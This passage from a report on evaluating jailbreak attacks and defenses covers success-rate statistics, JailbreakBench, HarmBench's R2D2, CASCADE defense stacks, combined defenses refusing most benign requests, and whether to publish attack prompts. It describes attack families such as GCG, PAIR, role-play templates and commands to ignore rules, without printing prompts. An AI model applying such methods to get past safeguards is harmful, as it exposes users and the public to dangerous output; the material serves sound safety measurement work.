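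Their main example is a 2023 paper that compared one GCG response with the best of 392 responses from its own method, Generation Exploitation. The success rates were 31% for GCG and 89% for Generation Exploitation. A fairer test would have given GCG 392 attempts too, using 392 of the 500 prompts it produced during its search.

The 2023 paper attributed its success to changing the model's decoding settings. Chouldechova and colleagues tested this by sampling 49 responses to each of 100 requests under each of 49 settings. The success rate for a single response stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. The share of requests with at least one success in 49 responses rose with temperature, because more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one. Most of the gain therefore came from counting the best of many responses.

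They also sent Llama 2-7B each of the same 160 requests 50 times, at a temperature of 2.0 and with no attack. For 83% of the requests, at least one response succeeded. In an earlier study that gave each attack about 50 tries, the best of 17 attacks reached 88% on this model, and most were below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, an attack that gets 50 tries should be compared with sending the plain request 50 times rather than once.

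The 83% is a doubtful measure of harm. In the earlier study, Llama 2 had complied with 31% of these requests on the first try, and some of the requests weren't harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at ten requests about political activities and judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in only one case. They considered seven borderline and two acceptable.

Using the same judge for both rates doesn't guarantee a valid comparison either. In one of their hypothetical examples, two models each have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. On the first model, it misses 24% of jailbreaks and wrongly flags 16% of harmless responses. On the second, it misses 10% of jailbreaks and wrongly flags 30% of harmless responses. The reported rates are 46% and 60%, a gap of 14 percentage points between equally vulnerable models.

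These conditions seem to rule out most published comparisons that report small differences, but a large difference can still be informative when the setups don't match exactly. If an attack with one try beats another with 50, the unequal budget only strengthens the result.

### How much a rate could vary by chance

Even a well-defined rate is uncertain when it comes from 100 behaviors. A common way to express this is a 95% confidence interval, from a method that would capture the true rate in 95% of repeated studies. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend the Wilson interval for small benchmarks:

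$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is the observed rate, $n$ is the number of behaviors and $z$ is 1.96. For 34 successes in 100, such as PAIR's result on GPT-4, the interval runs from 25.5% to 43.7%.

The simpler textbook interval, $\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})/n}$, gives 24.7% to 43.3%, which is close enough for most purposes. But it fails when the observed rate is near 0% or 100%. With no successes in 100 attempts, it runs from 0% to 0%, which implies that the attack can never work, while an exact calculation gives an upper limit of 3.6%. Across Bowyer and colleagues' simulations with 100 questions, the textbook interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time instead of 95%.

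These intervals treat the behaviors as a random sample from a larger set of possible requests. JailbreakBench uses deliberately chosen behaviors, so the intervals are only a rough guide to the rate on other requests. They also don't correct for a biased judge or show how much the rate would change if the attack were run again.

Drawing more responses per behavior can reduce uncertainty less than adding behaviors does. Suppose 100 behaviors get ten responses each, and 34% of the 1,000 responses succeed. Treating all 1,000 as independent gives a margin of error of about ±3 percentage points. If the ten responses to each behavior always agreed, the correct margin would be about ±9 points, the same as with one response per behavior. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating the standard error from groups of related answers. On one reading test, this made the standard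 error three times as large.

### Comparing two attacks on the same behaviors

When two attacks are tested on the same behaviors, a paired comparison can be much more precise than treating the results as separate samples. Suppose attack A succeeds on 40 of 100 behaviors and attack B on 30. With separate samples, the difference is 10 percentage points with a margin of error of ±13, so B could be the better attack.

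Now suppose the labels show that both attacks succeeded on 28 behaviors, only A on 12 and only B on two. The standard error of the paired difference is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{a+b}{n} - \left(\frac{a-b}{n}\right)^2\right)}$$

where $a$ and $b$ count the behaviors that only A or only B broke. The margin falls to ±7 points, which leaves A ahead. With so few disagreements, an exact test is safer. If the attacks were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 12 to two would occur about 1.3% of the time.

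Pairing helps when the attacks tend to succeed on the same behaviors, because it removes uncertainty about whether the list happened to be easy or hard. The margin would stay at ±13 if their successes were unrelated, and it would be wider if each attack tended to succeed where the other failed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites recent work in which pairing made comparisons several times more powerful.

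This calculation requires the label for each behavior, since the totals of 40 and 30 don't show the overlap. This is a good reason to publish labels even when a team withholds its prompts.

### Greedy decoding or repeated sampling

HarmBench and JailbreakBench both use greedy decoding, which makes results easier to repeat. But chatbots usually sample their responses, partly because greedy text can be bland and repetitive (*Refusal-Gated Decoding*, 2026). A model that refuses under greedy decoding may still comply in one in 20 sampled responses, and users who ask often enough will find them.

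In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four models without a jailbreak attack, repeating each request with five random seeds. At temperature 1.0, the response's label changed at least once for 13% to 24% of requests, depending on the model. At temperature 0, it still changed for 5% to 12%. Some of these changes came from the judge, and small differences in the GPUs' arithmetic probably contributed too.

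Larsen suggests one response at temperature 0, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones. For Llama 3.1 8B, one response matched the most common label 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1.0. This advice suits a team that wants to know what the model usually does, but not one worried about persistent attackers, who need only one success.

*Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) compared attacks that used equal amounts of compute. Using part of that compute to sample responses, instead of generating the usual single greedy response, raised success rates by up to 37 percentage points and could change which model looked safest.

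Monteuuis and colleagues found that changing the target model's temperature moved the attack success rate by up to 18 points, in no consistent direction. A shift that large exceeds many of the gaps that papers present as progress, and reporting the temperature takes little space. It therefore seems worth reporting, although the researchers concluded that papers need not do so.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because doing so changes the system being measured. A behavior with a 40% chance of success can become a certain failure, and one with a 60% chance can become a certain success.

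A team can reasonably report both: one greedy response for comparison with earlier papers, and repeated samples at the settings that users actually get. If it saves $n$ sampled responses for a behavior and $c$ of them succeed, it can estimate the chance of at least one success in any smaller number $K$:

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{K} \Big/ \binom{n}{K}$$

If three of 100 responses are successes, for example, the chance that ten of them drawn at random include at least one success is about 27%. Averaging this chance over all behaviors for each number of attempts $K$ gives a curve, and readers can pick the $K$ that fits the attacker they have in mind.

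### What to report with one rate

Along with the target model's settings and the judge's version, a complete report of one success rate should state:

- the number of successes and the total, and whether these count behaviors, prompts or responses;
- how the team handled empty entries, errors and retries;
- the maximum number of responses per behavior, the number of separate searches and the rule for stopping;
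- the other costs of the attack, such as gradient calculations and calls to a model that writes prompts;
- which judge guided the search, which one graded the result, and how many responses the final judge saw per behavior;
- the judge's temperature;
- the rate for unmodified requests with the same number of tries;
- a confidence interval, the method behind it, and the results of any repeated runs.

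The main result for PAIR on GPT-4 could read: "PAIR succeeded on 34 of 100 behaviors (95% interval 25.5% to 43.7%). It used up to 90 queries per behavior to find a prompt, and the final judgment was based on one response generated at temperature 0. We ran the attack once."

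## Submitting and testing a defense

A team can release a defense as code that wraps around an unchanged model, for example to block suspicious prompts before they reach the model, or as new model weights trained to resist attacks. Mazeika and colleagues call these system-level and model-level defenses, respectively. Outsiders need to be able to test either kind of defense with prompts that its developers never tried.

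### JailbreakBench's route and its five defenses

To add a wrapper to JailbreakBench, a team opens a pull request in the project's repository. All wrappers share one interface. A user loads a target model, passes it to the defense, and then sends prompts to the defended model much as they would to the original. To add an altered model, a team must first publish the weights on Hugging Face and then file a request. The maintainers are open to any defense or model, and their paper sets no minimum robustness.

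The library includes five wrappers:

- SmoothLLM makes ten copies of the prompt, changes 10% of the characters in each at random, and gets a response to every copy. Llama Guard labels the responses, and the user receives one from the majority side.
- The perplexity filter uses Llama-2-7B to calculate how improbable the prompt's text is. It blocks very improbable prompts, such as those containing gibberish.
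- Erase-and-Check deletes up to 20 tokens from the prompt, one at a time, and has Llama Guard check each shortened version. If the deletions remove an attacker's added string, Llama Guard sees the bare request.
- Synonym substitution replaces each word with a synonym with a probability of 5%.
- The last wrapper removes words that are not in an English dictionary.

Some of these defenses slow the system down considerably. SmoothLLM, for instance, needs ten responses to answer one prompt.

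### What the archived prompts show

Chao and colleagues tested the defenses by resending the prompts that each attack had found without them. These are the success rates on Vicuna:

| Defense | PAIR | GCG | Hand-written template | Prompt with random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 80% | 90% | 89% |
| SmoothLLM | 55% | 4% | 73% | 68% |
| Perplexity filter | 69% | 3% | 90% | 88% |
| Erase-and-Check | 0% | 17% | 1% | 24% |
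| Synonym substitution | 22% | 11% | 17% | 2% |
| Dictionary filter | 61% | 18% | 89% | 91% |

SmoothLLM cut GCG's success rate from 80% to 4%, but it cut that of prompt with random search only from 89% to 68%. GCG depends on an exact string, so a few changed characters can ruin it, while prompt with random search uses a template in ordinary English that still makes sense with typos. Although the 4% is only weak evidence for SmoothLLM, the 68% is strong evidence against it at these settings, because prompt with random search wasn't designed to get past the defense.

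A defense's effect also depends on the target model. On Llama-2, SmoothLLM cut the success rate of the "prompt with random search" attack from 90% to 0%. The attack had needed an average of 25 queries there, compared with two on Vicuna, so on Llama-2 it probably relied more on the string it found by random search, which SmoothLLM's character changes would break.

Some of the apparent protection may not come from the defenses. On GPT-3.5, PAIR's success rate fell from 71% to 17% with the perplexity filter. But the filter scores prompts the same way for every target, and it did not change PAIR's success rate on Vicuna. OpenAI may have changed GPT-3.5 between the two tests, or the prompts may have worked only some of the time. Resending the prompts without the filter on the same day as the filtered test would have shown how much of the drop came from the filter.

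### Why these rates are only a lower bound

All the results in the table come from transfer attacks. Chao and colleagues note that such attacks give only a lower bound on the worst-case success rate, for the following reasons:

1. The attack searches for a prompt that works on the undefended model. Nothing in the search favors prompts that would also get past the defense.
2. The evaluator sends this prompt to the defended system. If it works, the behavior is broken, and a better attack can't change that.
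3. If it fails, the evaluator has ruled out one prompt. Other prompts might work, and an attacker who knows about the defense can look for them.

Further searching can therefore add successes but never remove any. Let $B$ be the set of behaviors, $P_b$ the archived prompt for behavior $b$, and $D(P)$ the defended system's response to a prompt $P$. If the judge returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, then

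$$\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b \in B} \text{JUDGE}(D(P_b), b) \;\le\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b \in B} \max_{P}\, \text{JUDGE}(D(P), b)$$

The left side is the success rate with archived prompts, and the right side is the rate for an attacker who finds the best possible prompt for every behavior. For a defense with random steps, such as SmoothLLM, the inequality applies to average rates, and the rate in a single run can be slightly above or below its average.

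Prompts built on the undefended model can succeed almost as often as prompts built against the defense. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested a voting defense similar to SmoothLLM on Vicuna-7B with JailbreakBench's behaviors. In one run, prompts built on the undefended model succeeded on 54% of behaviors, compared with 60% for prompts built against the defense.

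The choice of attack mattered much more. When the attack added one fixed string to every request, the voting defense cut its success rate from 32% to 5%. A team that tested only this attack would have thought the defense was very strong. A filter for improbable text, similar to JailbreakBench's, blocked all 100 prompts with the fixed string but none of 100 prompts written in fluent sentences.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks had success rates above 90% against most of the published defenses it examined, although the papers introducing those defenses had reported rates near zero.

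### Checking whether a defense refuses too much

JailbreakBench also sends its 100 benign behaviors to each defended model and uses Llama-3-8B to label the refusals. Without a defense, Vicuna refused 9% of the behaviors and Llama-2 refused more than 60%. Chao and colleagues report that, at the settings they chose, the five defenses did not raise these rates substantially.

The maintainers flag any defense or model that refuses more than 90% of the benign behaviors. This threshold catches a system that refuses nearly everything, but it is lenient. If undefended Llama-2 answers 40 of the 100 benign requests, a defense could block 30 of those 40 without being flagged. On Vicuna, it could block 81 of the 91 requests that the model would otherwise answer.

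It would be better to limit how much a defense raises the refusal rate of the model it protects than to set a much lower threshold, because a threshold of 50% would flag Llama-2 even with no defense. The right refusal rate on the benign behaviors may still not be zero, since Chao and colleagues consider some of them borderline.

Alotaibi and Ahmed's results show that this weakness matters in practice. They combined seven defenses around Vicuna-7B, and the system failed to answer 83 of the 100 benign requests, compared with eight for the model alone. Even 83 is below JailbreakBench's threshold. For 23 of those 83 requests, none of the defenses had caused a refusal when tested alone, so testing them separately would have underestimated the problem. The combined system also refused 398 of 400 requests from OR-Bench, another test of excessive refusal.

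A low refusal rate doesn't show that the answers are still good. Chao and colleagues describe their refusal check as a quick way to spot overly cautious systems, and also recommend standard tests of knowledge and conversation.

### R2D2, HarmBench's trained defense

HarmBench's comparison focuses on defenses built into the model. Mazeika and colleagues also trained and released their own, Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2), which uses adversarial training: the model is trained against attacks that keep adapting to it.

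The main obstacle to adversarial training with GCG is the time it takes to generate each prompt, about 20 minutes. R2D2 keeps a pool of 180 attack prompts and reuses them instead of starting from scratch. At each of 500 training steps, it picks eight prompts from the pool, improves them with five rounds of GCG, and then updates the model. Generating eight new prompts at every step, 4,000 in all, would take about 1,300 hours on one A100. The R2D2 run took 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 GPU-hours.

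R2D2 trains the model with two penalties. Here $t$ is the agreeable opening line that GCG tries to elicit, and $f_\theta(t \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to it after the prompt $x$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{away}} = -\log\left(1 - f_\theta(t \mid x)\right), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{toward}} = -\log f_\theta(t_{\text{refusal}} \mid x)$$

The first penalty grows as the agreeable line becomes more likely, and the second grows as a fixed refusal, $t_{\text{refusal}}$, becomes less likely. The model also trains on ordinary conversations so that it stays useful.

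GCG succeeded on 5.9% of attempts against R2D2, compared with 31.8% against Llama 2 7B Chat. This is a better test than resending old prompts, because HarmBench ran GCG directly on the R2D2 model. But R2D2 was trained against GCG. It improved robustness to every attack in the study, but less so for attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR. Averaged over all attacks, Llama 2 7B Chat and 13B Chat were still more robust than R2D2.

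Since the weights are public, other teams could test R2D2. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024), which proposes a competing defense, found that R2D2's protection carried over poorly to other attacks. R2D2 also scored 6.0 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation and general knowledge, about 8% below the 6.5 scored by a standard Mistral chat model of the same size. Mazeika and colleagues say that R2D2 preserves general performance, while the later paper treats the drop as a drawback. Some of the gap in scores may come from differences in the two models' ordinary chat training.

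### CASCADE: combining defenses

Companies often use several defenses together, but most studies test them one at a time. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, published a controlled comparison of combinations, drawing on 19 attacks and 15 defenses. They worked in four steps:

1. They ran the attacks on six undefended models, using JailbreakBench's behaviors and HarmBench's classifier. Similar attacks got the same number of queries per behavior, from 5 to 80 depending on the group. Luo and Han then chose five attacks to represent the rest.
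2. They measured how much each defense, alone or combined with others of its type, lowered the quality of answers to ordinary requests. The types were prompt filters, changes to the prompt, and response filters. Only the best-scoring options went forward.
3. They tested these against the five attacks on Vicuna-7B and GPT-3.5.
4. They combined the preferred options across types and tested them again.

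A behavior counted as broken if any attempt within the query budget succeeded. Luo and Han recommend three combinations, depending on the user's priority:

| Priority | Defenses | Average cut in success rate | Change in answer quality | Size of added models | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Two prompt filters, a safety reminder, three response filters | 97.4% | −9.2% | 43.1 billion parameters | 2.16 s |
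| Answer quality | Two prompt filters, two response filters | 94.6% | −7.8% | 35.1 billion | 0.48 s |
| Low memory use | Two prompt filters | 86.7% | −9.6% | 7.1 billion | None |

The best single defense, a safety classifier called WildGuard that checked the prompt, cut success rates by 79.9% on average. Changing the prompt cut them by at most 30.5%, and the perplexity filter cut them by 19.2%. The filter's results followed a pattern similar to JailbreakBench's. On Vicuna, it cut the success rate of an attack with machine-made strings from 93% to 1% but didn't reduce the rates of the other four attacks at all. SmoothLLM apparently wasn't tested against attacks because it ranked too low on answer quality.

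The combinations also worked on two newer models, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, in tests on 200 HarmBench behaviors. The security combination cut attack success rates by 100% and 96.3%, respectively. It also rejected about 8% of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, while the undefended models rejected none.

A defense that greatly reduces attack success on average can still leave a model vulnerable to some attacks. The low-memory combination cut success rates on Gemini by 84.8% on average, but an attack in which another model rewrites the request still succeeded on 57% of behaviors. On GPT-5.4 mini, three of the five attacks had succeeded on no more than 7.5% of behaviors without any defense, so even a 100% cut in their success rates prevented few jailbreaks.

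CASCADE is also closer to a transfer test than to an adaptive one. Luo and Han chose the attacks for their success on undefended models, and acknowledge that this may miss attacks aimed at particular defenses. Four of the five attacks reuse fixed templates or strings. One of these is called "Adaptive", but the study used its published text unchanged. A small prompt filter stopped that attack completely but did not reduce the success of the rewriting attack on Vicuna. The filter may just be recognizing well-known jailbreak text.

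Alotaibi and Ahmed did attack their combined system directly. The attack succeeded on 2% of behaviors with all seven defenses, but on 57% without the safety classifier. Both studies therefore suggest that safety classifiers provide most of the protection. On its own, the classifier still let through 3% of one kind of attack and 19% of another.

### What a defense team should release

A success rate on archived prompts can become outdated as soon as someone designs a better attack. If the defense's code is available, anyone can run that attack and measure the new rate. Releasing the code, or the weights of an altered model, is therefore more important than reporting a low rate on archived prompts. A useful release would include:

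- the complete code or weights, with every threshold, prompt and random setting;
- the exact versions of any models inside the defense, and the order in which its parts run;
- results for each archived prompt with and without the defense, from the same day;
- the strongest adaptive attack that the team tried, with its attempt budget and success rate;
- refusal rates on the same benign requests with and without the defense, and a separate test of answer quality.

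## Deciding whether to publish the attack prompts

Once a team publishes an attack prompt, anyone can resend it to check the reported result or use it to get harmful answers, and developers can train a model to refuse that exact text. JailbreakBench publishes its prompts anyway, but the MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0, which Maple and colleagues released in October 2026, withholds its own.

### JailbreakBench's case for release

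Chao and colleagues expected their release to do more good than harm. Their case rests on four points:

- The code for most jailbreak attacks is already public, so malicious users can produce prompts themselves.
- Models learn from web data, so a search engine can find most of the information that the prompts elicit.
- Developers can make models safer by training them on jailbreak prompts.
- The team shared its prompts and results with leading AI companies before publishing.

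Withholding attack prompts does little to stop attackers who have the skill, time and hardware to generate their own with public code. It hinders other attackers more, because running GCG is slow even on a data-center GPU, while copying a stored prompt takes seconds. AI agents can now rebuild attacks from papers, so withholding prompts protects less than it did in 2024.

A stored prompt saves more effort on some target models than on others. Davies (2025) reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that the UK AI Security Institute could still jailbreak every frontier model, but that the time this took on some models had risen from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. Publishing a prompt for such a model saves everyone who copies it those seven hours.

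Whether to publish also depends on the kind of prompt. A GCG string tuned to one behavior on one model is of little use for anything else, but a hand-written template works with whatever request the user puts into it. JailbreakBench's list of 100 behaviors limits what the stored responses contain, but a reader can still use a stored template to make requests outside that list.

### What a search engine can't provide

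The claim that most of the information is on the web was already doubtful in 2024. In HarmBench's ten-minute search test, the searcher succeeded for only half of the behaviors from AdvBench, one of JailbreakBench's sources. A longer search would probably have found more, but some of JailbreakBench's behaviors, such as writing a phishing email, require a finished product rather than information.

Mazeika and colleagues use the term "differential harm" for what a model adds beyond a search engine. For example, published papers describe how to make some illegal drugs, so a model adds little by repeating them, but much more by comparing several and picking the method easiest to hide at home. HarmBench's contextual behaviors test this second kind of help, and a search found none of the sampled ones online.

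Models in 2026 can do far more of this work. They can adapt a plan to one person's circumstances, find the error in a failed attempt and answer follow-up questions. There also seems to be demand for such help. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, the terrorist group Boko Haram is reportedly training members to jailbreak models, partly to troubleshoot weapons. A commentary from the Combating Terrorism Center describes a new benchmark that measures how willing models are to help terrorists and how much practical help they give. The commentary calls the pilot results poor.

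The search-engine argument therefore holds better for JailbreakBench's original archive than for new submissions. The archived responses come from models about three years old, and most of the responses are no longer than 150 tokens. A prompt that works on a current model can give its user access to whatever that model can do.

HarmBench trims the contextual passages and releases only hashes of copyrighted text, and these precautions deal with a narrower risk. Hashes wouldn't work for most other behaviors, because a phishing email or a piece of malware has no single correct text to match.

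### Do public prompts make models safer?

Chao and colleagues cite two papers by other researchers that had used JailbreakBench's archived prompts within two months of the first version. They also cite earlier research that trained a model on jailbreak prompts.

A fixed archive may not be very good training data, though. Mazeika and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which training a model on a fixed set of harmful prompts had negative results. Even R2D2, which used constantly changing prompts for training, helped less against attacks unlike GCG.

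Developers also don't need public prompts if researchers can send them the prompts privately. Compared with private disclosure, publishing mostly helps academics and small companies that researchers wouldn't have thought to contact.

Private warnings also have problems. Chao and colleagues don't say how much notice they gave, and their paper's submission steps for later contributors don't include warning anyone. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel (2025) called for shared reporting systems and better protection for outside researchers. More recently, AI Frontiers argued that researchers still have no safe and reliable way to tell companies about jailbreaks. A well-connected team can probably reach the right people at OpenAI or Google, but a student with a new attack may not be able to.

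### Who gains most from a published prompt

Maple and colleagues suggest asking whether a release only documents a weakness or greatly reduces the effort, skill or money needed to exploit it. They consider the risk especially serious for open-weight models, because developers can't fix copies people have already downloaded.

Attackers need published prompts least for open-weight models. Davies reports that these models are about 15 times easier to break than closed ones. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025) tested eight of them and found that multi-turn attacks succeeded between 25.86% and 92.78% of the time. Someone with the weights can also train away many of the refusals and then needs no jailbreak.

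A published prompt probably saves attackers the most effort against well-defended hosted models. Vendors can fix these models in response. GCG's success rate fell after JailbreakBench's release, possibly because OpenAI did this. Most of the danger then falls between publication and the fix, which supports delaying release more than keeping the prompts secret permanently.

### Training to the test

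Publishing the prompts can also make the benchmark's results misleading. Suppose an attack succeeds on 40% of behaviors, and the model's developer then trains the model on the published prompts until they all fail. The success rate measured with those prompts falls to 0%. If the model learned only to recognize them, new prompts from the same attack may still succeed on 40% of behaviors.

Something like this may have happened with hand-written templates, which nearly stopped working on GPT-3.5 between two 2023 versions, even though plain harmful requests succeeded more often on the later one. The popular template in Chao and colleagues' archive also failed completely on the GPT models, and they suspect OpenAI had patched it.

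Developers can exploit a public judge even more directly, by running it inside the product and blocking every response it flags. The benchmark then reports no successes, because the only responses left are ones the judge considers safe. If $p$ is the true success rate without this filter and FNR is the judge's false negative rate, the true rate with the filter is

$$p \times \text{FNR}$$

If $p$ is 40%, attacks would still succeed 24% of the time with Llama Guard, which has a 60.9% false negative rate in JailbreakBench's comparison, and about 2% of the time with Llama-3-70B, which has a 5.5% rate. A filter built on a good judge is therefore a real defense that the score exaggerates only slightly, but one built on a poor judge can make an unsafe model look perfect.

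JailbreakBench's ban on using its judge doesn't apply to companies that never submit anything. There is little direct evidence that companies deliberately train on jailbreak benchmarks. Amin Karbasi, Cisco's chief AI scientist, says in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that if everyone scores 95% on a benchmark, companies may be training on it. He was talking about cybersecurity tests, and such scores could also mean that the models had become good enough to pass.

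### How long public benchmarks stay useful

In *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) tried to score this problem with a system called BenchRisk. They listed 57 ways a benchmark can mislead its users and 196 precautions against them, then checked which precautions 26 benchmarks had taken.

BenchRisk gives each problem a severity from 0 to 1, and each precaution reduces a problem's severity, likelihood or both. For example, letting developers run a benchmark as often as they like has a severity of 0.8. Restricting these runs cuts the likelihood by 70%, which earns 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.56 points. BenchRisk adds up the points and converts the total to a scale from 0 to 100.

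Twenty of the 26 benchmarks scored 11 or lower on longevity, which measures how well a benchmark resists becoming unreliable over time, and six of those scored 0. AILuminate, MLCommons' general safety benchmark, whose official prompts and judge are secret, scored highest at 75. The private version of ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, scored 52, while the public version scored 9.

These scores are expert estimates of risk, so they don't predict how many months a benchmark will last. They also favor secrecy by design, so public benchmarks unsurprisingly do badly. McGregor and colleagues compared the scores with how quickly models improved on seven benchmarks. They found the slowest progress on the private ARC-AGI puzzles but concede that seven benchmarks are far too few to support a conclusion.

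BenchRisk's creators also have a conflict of interest, because some of them helped create AILuminate and several, including McGregor, worked on the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark, which cites BenchRisk in support of withholding prompts. BenchRisk didn't score HarmBench or JailbreakBench, whose public prompts would probably earn them low longevity scores. But McGregor and colleagues don't think every benchmark should become more secret, and they accept that downloadable data can speed up research.

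### How the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark works

The MLCommons benchmark compares how a model responds to the same harmful request with and without an attack. Maple and colleagues ran it as follows:

1. They tested about 12,000 public practice prompts from AILuminate on 12 models. They kept those that drew unsafe responses from at least two models, and ranked them by how many models responded safely. From the top 75 in each of 11 hazard categories, two people chose 24, for a total of 264 seed prompts.
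2. They chose 12 known attacks from published research, practitioners' reports and community submissions. For each attack, they tried different settings on about 15 other prompts and kept the settings that worked best on three models.
3. They sent the seed prompts to eight open-weight models, both unchanged and altered by the attacks.
4. A set of language models acted as the judge. It scored each response from 0 to 2 for how far it treated the harmful act as acceptable, and again for how much practical help it gave. In most categories, a 2 on either scale made the response unsafe.
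5. They left one attack out of the analysis because of a problem with the judge, so the results cover 11.

The main measure is the Resilience Gap, the drop in the share of safe responses:

$$\text{RG} = \text{NVR}_{\text{baseline}} - \text{NVR}_{\text{attack}}$$

NVR is the non-violating response rate, or the percentage of responses that the judge considers safe. It fell from 88.92% to 81.35%, a gap of 7.57 points. In other words, unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. The effect varied a lot between categories:

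| Hazard category | Gap in points | Unsafe without attack | Unsafe under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 15.11 | 1.56% | 16.67% |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 14.20 | 3.65% | 17.85% |
| Non-violent crimes | 11.59 | 8.85% | 20.45% |
| Sex-related crimes | 9.58 | 7.29% | 16.87% |
| Child sexual exploitation | 9.57 | 5.21% | 14.78% |
| Intellectual property | 8.60 | 14.06% | 22.66% |
| Defamation | 8.29 | 11.46% | 19.74% |
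| Hate | 4.08 | 17.71% | 21.79% |
| Privacy | 2.89 | 17.71% | 20.60% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 1.99 | 14.06% | 16.05% |
| Sexual content | −2.64 | 20.31% | 17.67% |

The gaps were largest where models had been safest without an attack. But each baseline figure comes from 192 responses (24 prompts on eight models), so the 1.56% for violent crimes is just three unsafe responses.

Attacks that used role-play or templates drew unsafe responses 35.7% of the time, and those that put the request inside a structured format did so 32.8% of the time. Encodings, direct commands to ignore the rules, and small changes to the text each drew unsafe responses between 12.0% and 14.9% of the time.

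These rates don't measure how often models misbehave in ordinary use, because the team chose requests that most models handled safely but at least two didn't.

### What MLCommons publishes and withholds

| Material | Public | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | The classification system and broad categories | The specific attacks, altered prompts, code and settings, and which seed prompts each attack altered |
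| Judge | Its stages, scoring rules and error rates | The models inside it, their prompts, and how it combines their verdicts |
| Results | Each model's overall grades and Resilience Gap, plus averages across models by hazard and attack category | Each model's results by hazard or attack category |
| Records | None | Full prompts and responses, human labels and scoring records |

Authorized auditors and trusted researchers can see the withheld material under controlled conditions. Maple and colleagues base these rules on the worst realistic harm from each release, since nobody can take back a published result.

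Keeping the prompts secret does less to prevent misuse than it may seem, because all 12 attacks were already known and an attacker can find the methods elsewhere. MLCommons mainly hides which versions work best. Withholding the prompts probably does more to stop developers from training on them, though the seed prompts still come from a public set, which MLCommons plans to replace with AILuminate's private one.

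### Why the judge's errors limited the results

The team checked the judge against 859 labeled responses. Nine people labeled 40 of them, and their agreement on whether a response was unsafe was 0.88. Agreement was lower on the two underlying scales, at 0.54 for treating harm as acceptable and 0.63 for giving practical help. One person then labeled the other 819.

The judge missed 16.4% of the unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. Maple and colleagues preferred a judge that missed few unsafe responses, even if it raised more false alarms.

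These error rates can't apply to the main results. A judge that flags 37.9% of safe responses as unsafe should report at least 37.9% unsafe even if every response is safe. Yet the benchmark reported 18.65% unsafe responses under attack, and 35.7% for the most effective attack category. The labeled set probably contained more borderline responses and fewer plain refusals than the full run. An outsider could test this by reading a sample of the responses, but MLCommons doesn't publish them.

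Maple and colleagues withheld each model's results by hazard largely because of the errors. Child-safety experts had advised that such results would help organizations that respond to child sexual exploitation. But an MLCommons member organization suggested publishing such sensitive results only with margins of error. The team agreed, and decided they couldn't yet meet this condition for any category.

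One reason is that the judge outputs only yes or no, so the team could calculate a margin for chance variation but not for the judge's mistakes. Another is that each model answered only 24 unaltered prompts per category. Even with a perfect judge, if none of the 24 responses were unsafe, the true rate of unsafe responses could still be as high as 14%.

The human labels don't solve the problem either. One person assigned most of them, and they seemed to vary more with the model that wrote the response than with the labeler. An average error rate could therefore be wrong for any particular model.

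Withholding these results was reasonable, but margins of error are possible even with a yes-or-no judge. The team could ask people to label a random sample from each model and category, then use those labels to estimate the judge's errors. With eight models and 11 categories, 20 labels for each combination would come to 1,760, about twice the current number, and the margins would still be wide. For version 1.1, MLCommons plans a larger set of labels and a new judge, but it still expects to publish only averages across models for indiscriminate weapons.

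The overall grades have a related weakness. They compare each model's unsafe rate with a reference model's, which Maple and colleagues say absorbs some of the judge's errors. But false positives also push the two rates closer together. Suppose the true unsafe rate is 5% for the reference model and 10% for another model. The second rate is twice the first, which would earn a grade of "Fair". If the judge also flags 10% of safe responses, the reported rates are 14.5% and 19%. The second rate is then only 1.3 times the first, and the grade rises to "Good".

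### Can anyone check the MLCommons results?

Outsiders can't rerun the MLCommons benchmark, which is the obvious objection to it. They can get the same models and practice prompts and try well-known attacks, but a different result wouldn't show that MLCommons was wrong, because their attacks may differ from the ones it used. Maple and colleagues themselves write that measurements used to support safety claims should be open to falsification.

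They reply that authorized reviewers can examine the full evidence. That could work well, since a reviewer with the prompts, responses and code can check more than most readers of an open benchmark would. But this depends on who gets access and what they do with it.

So far, one member organization has reviewed the code for the attacks. Working-group members and outside experts saw preliminary results and the plan for what to publish, and child-safety experts reviewed how the team handled the child-safety category. Maple and colleagues don't name the organization or report that anyone has independently rerun the benchmark. One of the paper's authors works at Google DeepMind, and two of the eight models are Google's. This overlap is a good reason to have a reviewer with no ties to the companies involved, though it isn't a sign of bias.

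### Options between full release and secrecy

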